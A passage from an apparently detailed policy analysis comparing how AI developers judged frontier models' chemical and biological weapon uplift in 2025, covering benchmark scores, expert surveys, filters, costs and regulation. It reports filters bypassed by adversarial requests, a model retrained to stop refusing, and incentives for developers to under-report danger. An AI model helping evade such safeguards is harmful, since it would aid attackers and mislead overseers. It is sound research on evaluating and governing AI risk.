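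Google publishes no such scale for CBRN, though its alert threshold for automated AI research is a specific average score on a public benchmark. Google called its CBRN assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro "qualitative", so outsiders can't tell how far that model fell below the alert threshold or whether the threshold changed that summer. The explanation that the verdict reflected uncertainty gained some support in November 2025, when Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the capability threshold.

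In its technical report, which covered versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 17 June, Google wrote that models developed before the next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach the CBRN threshold. It released Deep Think 45 days after that date. The forecast allowed for exceptional jumps in capability, which would trigger an extra round of testing, and Google treated Deep Think as such a jump.

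### The same tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Google tested both models internally with the same two methods: multiple-choice tests and open-ended questions on separate steps towards a weapon. Specialists assessed the answers to the open-ended questions. Outside groups also tested both models using their own methods. The table compares the published findings.

| Evidence on CBRN | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
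|---|---|---|
| Six multiple-choice tests | Beat every earlier Gemini model on all six | Beat every earlier Gemini model on all six |
| Open-ended questions | Often detailed and accurate, but did not get past all the key bottleneck steps | More detailed and sometimes more accurate, but did not get past all the key bottleneck steps |
| Outside testers | In chemistry and biology, steps too broad to enable an attacker | Interim result: some specific and actionable help, with errors only an expert would spot |
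| Fifteen-expert exercise | None reported | Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack |
| Alert threshold | Not met | Met |
| Capability threshold | Not reached | Undecided |

The six tests were SecureBio's early virology test, three FutureHouse sets and two parts of WMDP. Google shuffled the order of the answers over 100 runs and averaged the results. If Deep Think had been no better than its predecessor and the six tests were independent, it would have scored higher on all six only one time in 64, so the gain is probably real. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten its predecessors just as consistently, and Google cleared it. Google also described Pro's scores as statistically higher and Deep Think's only as higher.

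The open-ended questions bear more directly on the capability threshold because they follow the steps an attacker would take. Specialists gave Deep Think the prompts they had used on earlier models and found some of its answers more precise and more realistic in practice than before. Their conclusion about bottlenecks, the difficult steps on which an attack depends, was almost word for word the same for both models.

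In May, Google wrote that Pro did not consistently or completely get a user through the key bottleneck stages, "and therefore does not cross" the threshold. In August, it reached the same conclusion about Deep Think but did not clear the model. If failure at the bottlenecks was enough to clear Pro, something other than the open-ended questions must have led to the different verdict on Deep Think.

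Outside testing provides the best evidence that the model changed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, experts in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a defined mission and used the model to build a plan within set limits of time and resources. The testers graded the plan for scientific and practical feasibility. They found accurate detail in some scenarios but judged the steps too general to be useful to an attacker. Testers of Deep Think reported in interim results that its help was specific, sometimes actionable and better planned. They also saw limitations similar to those of earlier models, including inconsistent answers. Google did not report whether the same groups had repeated the same scenarios, and it launched the model before the testing was finished.

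Google's finding also covers more than biology. Google said that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in "certain CBRN scenarios and stages", and it withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse. The open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not chemical ones. Biology is the most likely source of the concern, because at least half of the published test material relates to it, but Google never said which kind of weapon led to the alert.

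### "Exceptional differences" and "the trend"

Google's mention of "exceptional differences" from earlier models seems to conflict with its statement in the summary of the CBRN results that Deep Think "continues the trend".

The word "exceptional" comes from the framework's condition for testing a model outside the regular schedule. Google had to decide whether Deep Think met that condition before it had the results. General benchmarks support the description. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 60.7%, enough for a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%.

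In the other areas where Google tests for danger, the differences were much smaller. Deep Think solved 3 of the 13 hardest challenges in one set of hacking tests and Pro solved 1, and outside testers found its cyber abilities similar to those of earlier models. Its performance on AI research tasks was "broadly similar" to Pro's. Its awareness of its own situation, which matters for a model's ability to deceive its overseers, was similar to that of earlier models. The exceptional gains were in mathematics, coding and academic reasoning.

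Part of the general gain came from letting the model work longer on each question and combine several lines of thought. Both models' knowledge ends in January 2025, so Deep Think probably knew few biological facts that Pro had no chance to learn. A persistent user could have asked Pro the same question several times, but a novice lacks the knowledge to choose the best answer. Deep Think makes that choice for the user, so its stronger reasoning could plausibly provide real uplift.

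The two phrases are therefore compatible. Deep Think was both an unusual advance in general reasoning and a continuation of the existing rise in CBRN ability. The phrase about continuation matters more for the biology verdict because it describes the CBRN results. It doesn't rule out a large gain, since Google put no figure on the trend, and a model on a steep trend can cross a fixed threshold. But Google had used nearly the same phrase about Gemini 2.5 Pro, describing a general trend from 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro.

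### A new method and a new model

Google said its finding that Deep Think had met the alert threshold rested mainly on the model's general capabilities and an exercise with fifteen experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. The experts tried to get dangerous help from the model in specific scenarios that covered everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then surveyed them on how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

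Google does not appear to have run this exercise on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May model card and the technical report both name only two internal methods, the multiple-choice tests and the open-ended questions. In the Deep Think card, Google said it had "additionally" carried out the expert exercise for that model. Experts also worked through attack scenarios in the outside role-play on Pro, but Google reported no survey of how much Pro would raise an attacker's chances.

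The next table shows which combinations of model and method Google has reported.

| | Regular internal tests | Fifteen-expert exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Higher scores than before, bottlenecks not passed, cleared | No result |
| Deep Think | Higher scores again, bottlenecks not passed | Substantial uplift in some parts, alert threshold met |

Without the missing result for Pro, nobody can separate the effect of the new method from that of the new model. Suppose the experts thought that Deep Think tripled an attacker's chance of completing some stage. If they would have said 2.8 times for Pro, nearly all of the change in the verdict came from the new method. If they would have said 1.2 times, most of it came from the new model. Both possibilities fit everything Google has published.

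Google gave some credit to its evaluation method, saying that its "evolving evaluations process" with internal and external experts had made the company better at identifying both areas of significant uplift and gaps in the model's knowledge.

Google's descriptions of the two models weakly suggest that the model changed too. Google wrote in May that Pro provided "incremental uplift" over an ordinary search, and in August that experts saw "substantial uplift" from Deep Think in some parts of an attack. But different people reached the two judgements by different methods, and neither word has a number attached. Google had also written that Pro could lower barriers across several stages of certain attacks, which is hard to distinguish from its summary of Deep Think as providing uplift in some stages of some attacks.

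Deep Think's general capabilities don't settle the question either. Better reasoning probably makes a model more useful to an attacker, and Google was entitled to take that into account. But Google had seen "marked improvements across the board" in Gemini 2.5 Pro over 2.0 Pro and still found that 2.5 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN.

The order of events also differed from the framework's. Under the February text, a model first meets an alert threshold on the early warning tests, and Google then brings in experts as needed to judge how close the model is to the capability threshold. With Deep Think, signals from the regular tests helped Google choose the scenarios, but the experts' judgement was a main reason for declaring the alert. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now says explicitly that alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments. The February text let Google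 supplement the early warning tests with others, so it did not forbid using expert judgement this way, but it gave readers no reason to expect that an expert survey could trigger an alert.

Google could easily have filled the gap in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still available, and the same experts could have worked through some scenarios with each model without knowing which one they were using. Anthropic did a partial version of this check when it regraded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

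### A survey without published numbers

Despite these problems, the expert exercise addressed the right question. Google's threshold concerns uplift, which multiple-choice scores don't measure. The survey covered uplift directly, using web searches as the comparison, and included time saved, which exam-style tests miss.

Google published neither the estimates nor the scale. The phrase "substantial uplift" is hard to interpret because the experts disagreed about an attacker's chances without the model. For example, one expert might think the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, while another thinks it raises the chance from 10% to 15%. The first estimate triples the chance but adds only 0.2 percentage points, while the second raises it by half and adds 5 points. Either expert could call the uplift substantial, but the second estimate implies 25 times as many additional successful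 attacks.

Uplift in "some parts" of an attack is also difficult to convert into uplift for the whole. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. Four each have a 50% chance of success and the fifth, the bottleneck, has a 2% chance, so the overall chance is about 0.13%. If a model raises two of the easier steps to 75%, the overall chance rises to about 0.28%, which is more than double, but the attack still fails more than 99% of the time. Whether this is a "substantial increase" under Google's definition depends on whether one uses the ratio or the difference, which the definition leaves open.

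Google chose the scenarios partly because earlier tests had suggested that the model was strong there. This is a sensible way to search for danger, but the results therefore describe the model at its most worrying rather than on average. More than half the experts worked for Google. That need not have biased them towards alarm, since a finding of danger creates work for their employer, but outsiders can't compare their answers with those of the external experts. OpenAI surveyed only seven experts on ChatGPT agent, a smaller group, but it at least published an average rating.

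Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They argue that expert probing can prove a dangerous ability exists, but can't by itself show that a model helps non-experts as a group more than public sources do. Showing that, they say, requires criteria fixed in advance and an explicit baseline. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write attack plans with or without a model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which writers had used one. Like Google's experts, the graders estimated chances of success, but for plans that non-experts had written.

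In that study the plans written with a model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Specialists can therefore rate a model's help highly in a field where it has no confirmed effect on what non-experts achieve. This makes a survey of experts who used the model themselves weak evidence about novices, though it doesn't show that Google's experts were wrong about Deep Think, since the model, scenarios and users were different. Google accepted in general terms, in the September 2025 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

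The survey's weaknesses matter less for the alert than for the capability threshold. An alert requires only a good reason to investigate further, and the large gains that specialists see at some stages of an attack are reason enough, even if they disagree about the numbers. The threshold requires a judgement about the attacker's overall ability to cause mass casualties. The fifteen experts' published conclusion is only that the model provides uplift in some parts of an attack, and Google asked for more detailed study before deciding.

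## Comparable models that drew no such verdict

If test scores had required the three precautionary verdicts, other models with similar scores should have received them too. Several strong models released in the same months received none. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 eight days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b nineteen days after the agent. Meta's Llama 4 and R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out that spring. All but Grok 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

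### Grok 4

xAI published no safety report when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July, an event covered in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the omission on 17 July, the day of the ChatGPT agent launch. The report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), followed on 20 August. The table adds two later versions, from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. xAI removed the safeguards before measuring these abilities.

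| Test | Human experts | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, questions without images | 22% (whole test) | 60% | 55% | 61% |
| WMDP, biology questions | 61% | 87% | 85% | 87% |
| BioLP-bench, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 38% | 47% | 39% | 37% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | 76% | Not reported | 79% |
| Multi-step cloning problems | 60% | 45% | Not reported | 46% |
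| Interpreting figures from papers | 77% | 29% | Not reported | 34% |

ProtocolQA offers the best like-for-like comparison with another company's model. OpenAI's o3, which the company had cleared in April, scored 78% on it, about the same as Grok 4. Grok 4 looks weaker than Claude Opus 4 on laboratory questions. Opus 4 matched or beat the human level on three of four FutureHouse sets, according to Anthropic, while Grok 4 scored below the human level on all three that xAI reported.

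Grok 4's virology score of 60% is hard to compare with o3's 44%, because o3 also took the questions with images. The test has 322 questions, 101 of them without images, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025). If xAI used those 101 questions, Grok 4 would have needed to answer about 36% of the image questions correctly to match o3's overall score. The published figures don't show whether it would have done better or worse. The consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71%, and xAI did not explain the difference.

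xAI called biology the "area of highest concern" and wrote that Grok 4 significantly exceeded human experts. Citing Brent and McKelvey, it also stated that frontier models significantly lower the barrier to creating biological weapons. That is a firmer claim of danger than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google made in announcing their verdicts. xAI nevertheless concluded that Grok 4, with its protections in place, presented a low overall risk of malicious use.

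xAI could hold both positions because it had no capability threshold for biology. In its *Risk Management Framework*, published on the same day as the card, xAI (2025) set a different condition for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had built with SecureBio. This condition applies to the product with its protections on. A model that knows very little and a model that outperforms every virologist can both meet it, provided the filters work. It is also a fairly lenient condition, since OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke had said in June that blocking even 99% of harmful use would not be enough.

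xAI had earlier considered setting limits on test scores. In a draft of 20 February, xAI (2025) gave example limits of 15% on the virology test, 65% on the WMDP biology questions, 50% on ProtocolQA and 20% on BioLP-bench, and wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok stayed within its limits. Grok 4 exceeded all four. But the draft figures were placeholders, and they make most sense as limits for a model that refuses dangerous questions, since GPT-4 had already scored 82% on the WMDP set. The August version contained no such limits for biology, so no score on these tests could have triggered a verdict.

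xAI did act on the scores, putting filters on every version of the product because of Grok 4's "strong dual-use biological capabilities". The filters block detailed help with five critical steps towards a weapon, which xAI had identified with SecureBio, RAND, the American standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. xAI did not say when it switched them on, so Grok 4 may have lacked them for part of the six weeks before the card appeared. In November, xAI still called its filters "initial mitigations" and reported that the input filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and 20% of requests that used an adversarial technique. It kept the critical-steps approach in its framework of 31 December (xAI (2025)).

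So xAI took one of the main practical steps that the other three companies took, but did so without making a finding about the model's danger. An early LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, said that the framework as a whole did very little to reduce risk, but its main complaints concerned other dangers, and it called the approach to misuse merely disappointing.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

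gpt-oss provides a closer comparison because OpenAI judged it under the same framework as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI can't recall published weights or add filters to copies that other people run, so it tested the most dangerous version of the model that it could make, as well as the one it released. Its researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, to search the web better and to solve biology problems, and they kept the result private.

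Wallace and colleagues found that this retrained version beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too, probably because Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss. The retrained model averaged about the same as o3 on four tests from SecureBio, but SecureBio's overall judgement placed it below o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High capability.

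The next table sets it beside ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had just treated as High.

| Test | Reference point | ChatGPT agent | gpt-oss-120b, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Experts, about 20% | Above | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Human average, 40% | Above | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median expert, 42% | Below | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; consensus, 80% | Between the two | Between the two |
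| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | No result in the July card | Below |

The agent and gpt-oss fall on the same side of every reference point on the four tests that OpenAI reported for both. OpenAI said it could not be sure whether the agent had reached High, but it found that gpt-oss had not. The agent may well have scored higher than gpt-oss within the same ranges, since in July it led the models tested on ProtocolQA. OpenAI did not settle this, because Wallace and colleagues used o3 rather than the agent as their closed-model baseline.

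TroubleshootingBench, the fifth test, was new. Outside reviewers had asked for a test of faulty protocols with answers a model could not find online. OpenAI had PhD scientists document 52 procedures they had used and write three questions about each. It published a preset indicative threshold of 36.4%, whereas the o3 card had no such figure. Every model in the comparison, including o3, scored below the threshold.

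Outside testing gives some support to the new-evidence account. SecureBio examined both models within weeks of each other, found new abilities in the agent, and ranked gpt-oss below o3. The two verdicts match these findings, and the company, framework and review panel were the same for both. But both comparisons use o3 as the baseline. If o3 should have counted as High in April, as AI Lab Watch suspected, then scoring slightly below it is little reason to clear gpt-oss.

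### DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Meta's Llama 4

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what existing open models could do in biology. It first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which made some biology results for a leading Chinese model public. The retrained gpt-oss beat R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests when R1-0528 could search the web. The retrained model roughly matched o3 on those tests, so R1-0528 was probably only a few points behind o3.

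These results may understate R1-0528's abilities. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to bring out its abilities but did not do the same with R1-0528, though an attacker could. SecureBio's set-up for giving R1-0528 web access also introduced some uncertainty.

DeepSeek had no published threshold for R1-0528 to cross. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had such policies at the end of 2025, none of them Chinese. The lack of a verdict on R1-0528 is therefore not evidence of how dangerous DeepSeek thought the model was.

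While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, two more Chinese open models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found them competitive with its retrained model and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the abilities of open models. That conclusion depended partly on the timing of other companies' releases. TroubleshootingBench was an exception, since both the retrained and the ordinary gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it.

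Llama 4 is the least informative case. *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, Meta's model card for one of the two Llama 4 models, dates the release to 5 April 2025 and includes a heading for critical risks. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, quotes a passage in which Meta lists help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials as an area of extra attention. The passage describes adversarial testing and early work with subject experts, but gives no score, threshold or finding on whether the model had reached a level of concern.

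Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* defined moderate and high risk by how much uplift a model gives towards carrying out a threat scenario. Meta would stop developing a model that reached a further, critical level if it could not reduce the risk. Its release of Llama 4's weights implies that it judged the model acceptable under this framework, but that passage gives outsiders no biology result to compare with o3's. Llama 4 may have drawn no verdict because it was a weaker model.

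### Similar scores under different rules

Results relative to o3 allow a rough comparison across the companies.

| Model | Biology results next to o3's | Developer's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Its successor, Opus 4.1, was level on the virology test | Stronger safeguards unless the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent | Level on a sample of the virology test, ahead on literature questions | High if it can meaningfully help novices | Treated as High |
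| Grok 4 | Level on ProtocolQA (76% against 78%) | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | "Low risk", with filters |
| gpt-oss-120b, retrained | Level on SecureBio's tests, mostly behind on OpenAI's | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Not High, weights published |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Probably a few points behind on SecureBio's tests | No published policy | No verdict, weights published |
| Llama 4 | No comparable score | Uplift towards a threat scenario | Weights published |

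Five models were roughly level with o3 or slightly behind it, but only two received precautionary verdicts. Differences in testing explain some of this. xAI relied on public question sets, and the Future of Life Institute credited neither xAI nor DeepSeek with a human uplift trial, so Grok 4 and R1-0528 have no figure to compare with Anthropic's 2.53 for Opus 4. A trial might have shown that Grok 4 helped novices much less than Opus 4 did, or just as much.

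The effect of a missing test also depends on the developer's rule. Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, so too little testing should have prevented clearance. Under xAI's rule, a missing trial did not affect the release.

Differences in tools are a more serious problem for the comparison. Ordinary question sets barely measure the skill at combining sources that set ChatGPT agent apart, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how much they help a novice with a long project. OpenAI narrowed this gap by retraining gpt-oss on the browsing data it had used for deep research, but the retrained model could not read images, which limits its use for troubleshooting in a laboratory.

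Precautions can be harder to justify for open-weight models. In the invented figures used earlier, a catastrophic misuse counts as a loss of 100 and adding filters as a loss of 5, so a developer should add filters once the chance of misuse exceeds 5%. Users can remove filters from an open-weight model, so the main precaution is to withhold it. If withholding it counts as a loss of 20, the break-even point rises to 20%. A developer that thinks each of two models carries a 10% chance of misuse could then consistently add filters to the hosted one and publish the other.

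Competing open models further weaken the case for withholding a new one. Suppose existing open models already create an 8% chance of misuse and the new release would raise it to 10%. Withholding the new model prevents only 2 points of expected harm but causes a loss of 20. Wallace and colleagues reasoned similarly. Because OpenAI could do so little after release, they gave more weight than in earlier launches to what gpt-oss added to existing technology. They also warned that a series of open releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added little.

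That reasoning concerns whether to publish a model, but OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do compared with tools available in 2021, so the existence of R1-0528 should not make gpt-oss any less likely to be High. OpenAI also had reason to be more cautious with gpt-oss, because it could withdraw or restrict ChatGPT agent if the danger proved real but could not do the same with gpt-oss. But a precautionary High verdict would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss, which gave OpenAI a reason to require stronger proof of danger than it had required for ChatGPT agent.

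Under xAI's rule, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with the same filters and called the remaining risk low, whatever the planning trial had shown. Under Anthropic's written rule, xAI would have struggled to clear Grok 4, because the model had beaten the virology experts' average and xAI had run no uplift trial. The virology score alone would not have prevented clearance, since Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 after it too had passed that average. High scores were enough to make xAI install filters, but whether a company also declared that its model might have crossed a danger threshold depended on whether it had such a threshold and where its rule placed the burden of proof.

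## Regulation, reputation and cost as possible motives

Companies whose models had similar scores in 2025 reached different verdicts, and their written rules explain much of the difference. Outside pressures may explain some of the rest. A pressure is a plausible cause only if it existed before the verdict and pushed towards caution. The case for it is stronger if companies under the same pressure acted alike.

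### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes planned workshops with developers for the final round of drafting, so companies could see the Code's likely content before any of the three verdicts. The Code was due in May, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, but came out on 10 July.

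The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do. They must leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, tests that don't bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get round. They may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable, and must first send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the margin. The chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities among the sources of risk, and its preamble endorses precaution where the science doesn't yet permit a full assessment.

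A verdict of "cannot rule out" fits these requirements well, because a model close to a threshold has little margin left. But the companies adopted the idea of a margin before the Code did. Google described its buffer in May 2024, and Anthropic's "sufficiently far" rule took effect in October 2024, a month before the first draft of the Code. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules.

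The enforcement dates gave the companies little reason to hurry. The AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). All three models came out before 2 August, Deep Think by one day, so they would probably count as existing models and not face enforcement until 2027. Fear of enforcement alone would have been a stronger reason for caution about models released that autumn.

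The Code also doesn't account for OpenAI's different treatment of o3 and ChatGPT agent. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter named o3 as an example of a model the chapter covers. OpenAI faced the same prospective duties for both models but classified only the agent as High.

On 21 July, two months after its verdict, Anthropic said it would sign the Code (CADE, *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Google said on 30 July that it would sign (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), two days before it released Deep Think. That is the closest match in time between the Code and a verdict. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing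 brought these benefits whether or not a company had declared any of its models dangerous. xAI signed the safety chapter without having issued a precautionary verdict on Grok 4.

### The US moratorium and California's SB 53

In 2025, some American lawmakers tried to limit state regulation of AI while others tried to expand it. On 22 May, hours before Anthropic released Opus 4, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. In California, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill SB 53 on 9 July to require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

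| Date (2025) | Event | Verdicts it could have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| March | Third draft of the EU Code | All three |
| 22 May | House passes the moratorium | OpenAI's and Google's; Anthropic's only while the bill was pending |
| 1 July | Senate removes the moratorium | OpenAI's and Google's |
| 9 July | SB 53 gains its transparency duties | OpenAI's and Google's |
| 10 July | Final text of the EU Code | OpenAI's and Google's |
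| 2 August | EU duties begin | All three, since companies knew the date in advance |
| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 | None, except through expectation |

An alarming verdict that summer would have helped opponents of the moratorium by making state regulation look more necessary. That suited Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium in June. It did not suit OpenAI or Google, which had both asked the White House in March for federal rules that would override state laws. If lobbying interests had shaped the verdicts, these two companies should have been more reluctant than Anthropic to raise an alarm. Their verdicts did come later than Anthropic's, and Google's was the most limited, but both companies still issued one.

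SB 53 is an even less likely motive. In July it was still a bill and might have failed, as Wiener's stricter bill did in 2024 when Newsom vetoed it. It required companies to publish a framework and follow it, so a company could comply while clearing every model it made.

Each verdict came within two weeks of one of the dated events from May to August in the table, but this timing is weak evidence of a link. Between 1 May and 31 August, 90 of the 123 days fell within two weeks of one of those events, so three release dates picked at random from that period would all have done so about 39% of the time (0.73³).

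### Missing model cards and public promises

Google and OpenAI had a reputational problem in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, through the G7 in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google had told them a week earlier that a report was coming. They also criticised OpenAI for publishing its deep research system card weeks after releasing the product, and noted complaints that Meta's Llama 4 report was too short. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told them the companies were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

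This criticism gave Google and OpenAI a reason to publish their next safety reports on time and in more detail, and both reported on their tests when they released their summer models. It gave them less reason to reach a particular conclusion, since a prompt, detailed report clearing the model would also have answered the complaint. The order of the verdicts also fits poorly with a reputational motive, because Anthropic acted first and was not a target of the article. xAI drew similar criticism in July for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and it responded with a model card but no precautionary verdict.

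In Seoul the companies had also promised to define levels of intolerable risk and not to release models that they could not keep below them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, helped to develop such promises in 2023. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to work partly through embarrassment, because a company would try hard not to fall short of a standard it had announced. If concern for reputation made Anthropic apply its written rule more faithfully in May than in February, the change would be a reinterpretation, but one that brought the company closer to its policy. But Meta and xAI had made the Seoul promise too, so the promise can't explain why some companies issued verdicts and others did not.

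The verdicts earned some praise, but a company seeking good publicity could not have counted on it. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, presented OpenAI's safeguards as a model for the industry. She also asked how well the filters would withstand attempts to evade them and how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed wider access. The general press concentrated on the danger. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted a comment from the newsletter Transformer that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

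### What the safeguards cost

The main ongoing drawbacks of a precautionary verdict are extra computing expense and wrongly blocked users. Anthropic gave figures for both in its February 2025 research on filters that screen questions and answers. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing cost of running it. An earlier version had resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

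An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless conversations. If the same traffic contained ten dangerous conversations and the filters stopped them all, the developer would refuse 380 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Many of the people refused would be biologists and students, for whom the model might be most useful.

The filters also took a lot of staff time. Karnofsky lists building them into Anthropic's products, handling complaints from blocked customers, deciding who deserved an exemption, and getting partner companies to run the same protections. He was unsure whether the goal had been worth the effort and priority it received.

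Much of that effort comes before the first protected release, so later models cost less to protect. Suppose, in the invented units used earlier, that filters cost 4 to build and 1 to run on each model, and that a catastrophic misuse counts as a loss of 100. A developer considering a single model should build filters only if the chance of that misuse exceeds 5%. Once the filters exist, using them on the next model is worthwhile at any chance above 1%. A developer that put the chance at 3% for two successive models could rightly leave the first unprotected and protect the second, provided that it had built the filters in the meantime for a more dangerous model it expected later.

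All three companies had paid much of the cost of their safeguards before their verdicts. Anthropic had tested its new filters on Sonnet 3.7, OpenAI had put early versions of its protections on o3, and Google said its security already met the required level. Running costs still mattered, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the new safeguards on the same day as Opus 4.

The readiness of the filters supports the reinterpretation account. But a company builds safeguards when it expects to need them, so rising test scores could have caused both the filters and the verdicts. Readiness alone doesn't show that cost decided the verdicts.

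Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its security requirements by revising which insiders its defences had to stop. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a quiet weakening. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the original goal included stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The revision may have made ASL-3 easier to declare, but by then Anthropic had already planned to protect its next leading model.

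### The incentive to stay silent

In June 2025, Epoch AI's reviewers pointed out the incentive to under-report danger. This incentive grows with the cost of the safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring that it had reached the higher thresholds, because doing so could require very expensive protections or even a pause. Karnofsky described the same pressure from inside the company, but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

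Cost pressure was weaker at ASL-3, where Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had been able to adopt the safeguards "at reasonable costs". On the day it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, for which it had no practical safeguards. Cost could explain this pattern, but so could the test results, since Opus 4 performed much like its predecessor on most of the ASL-4 evaluations.

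OpenAI's decisions fit the same pattern of a company being more cautious where caution was less burdensome. It treated ChatGPT agent as High but cleared gpt-oss, and only ChatGPT agent could be protected with filters. SecureBio's lower rating of gpt-oss is an alternative explanation here too.

### Charges of exaggeration and of delay

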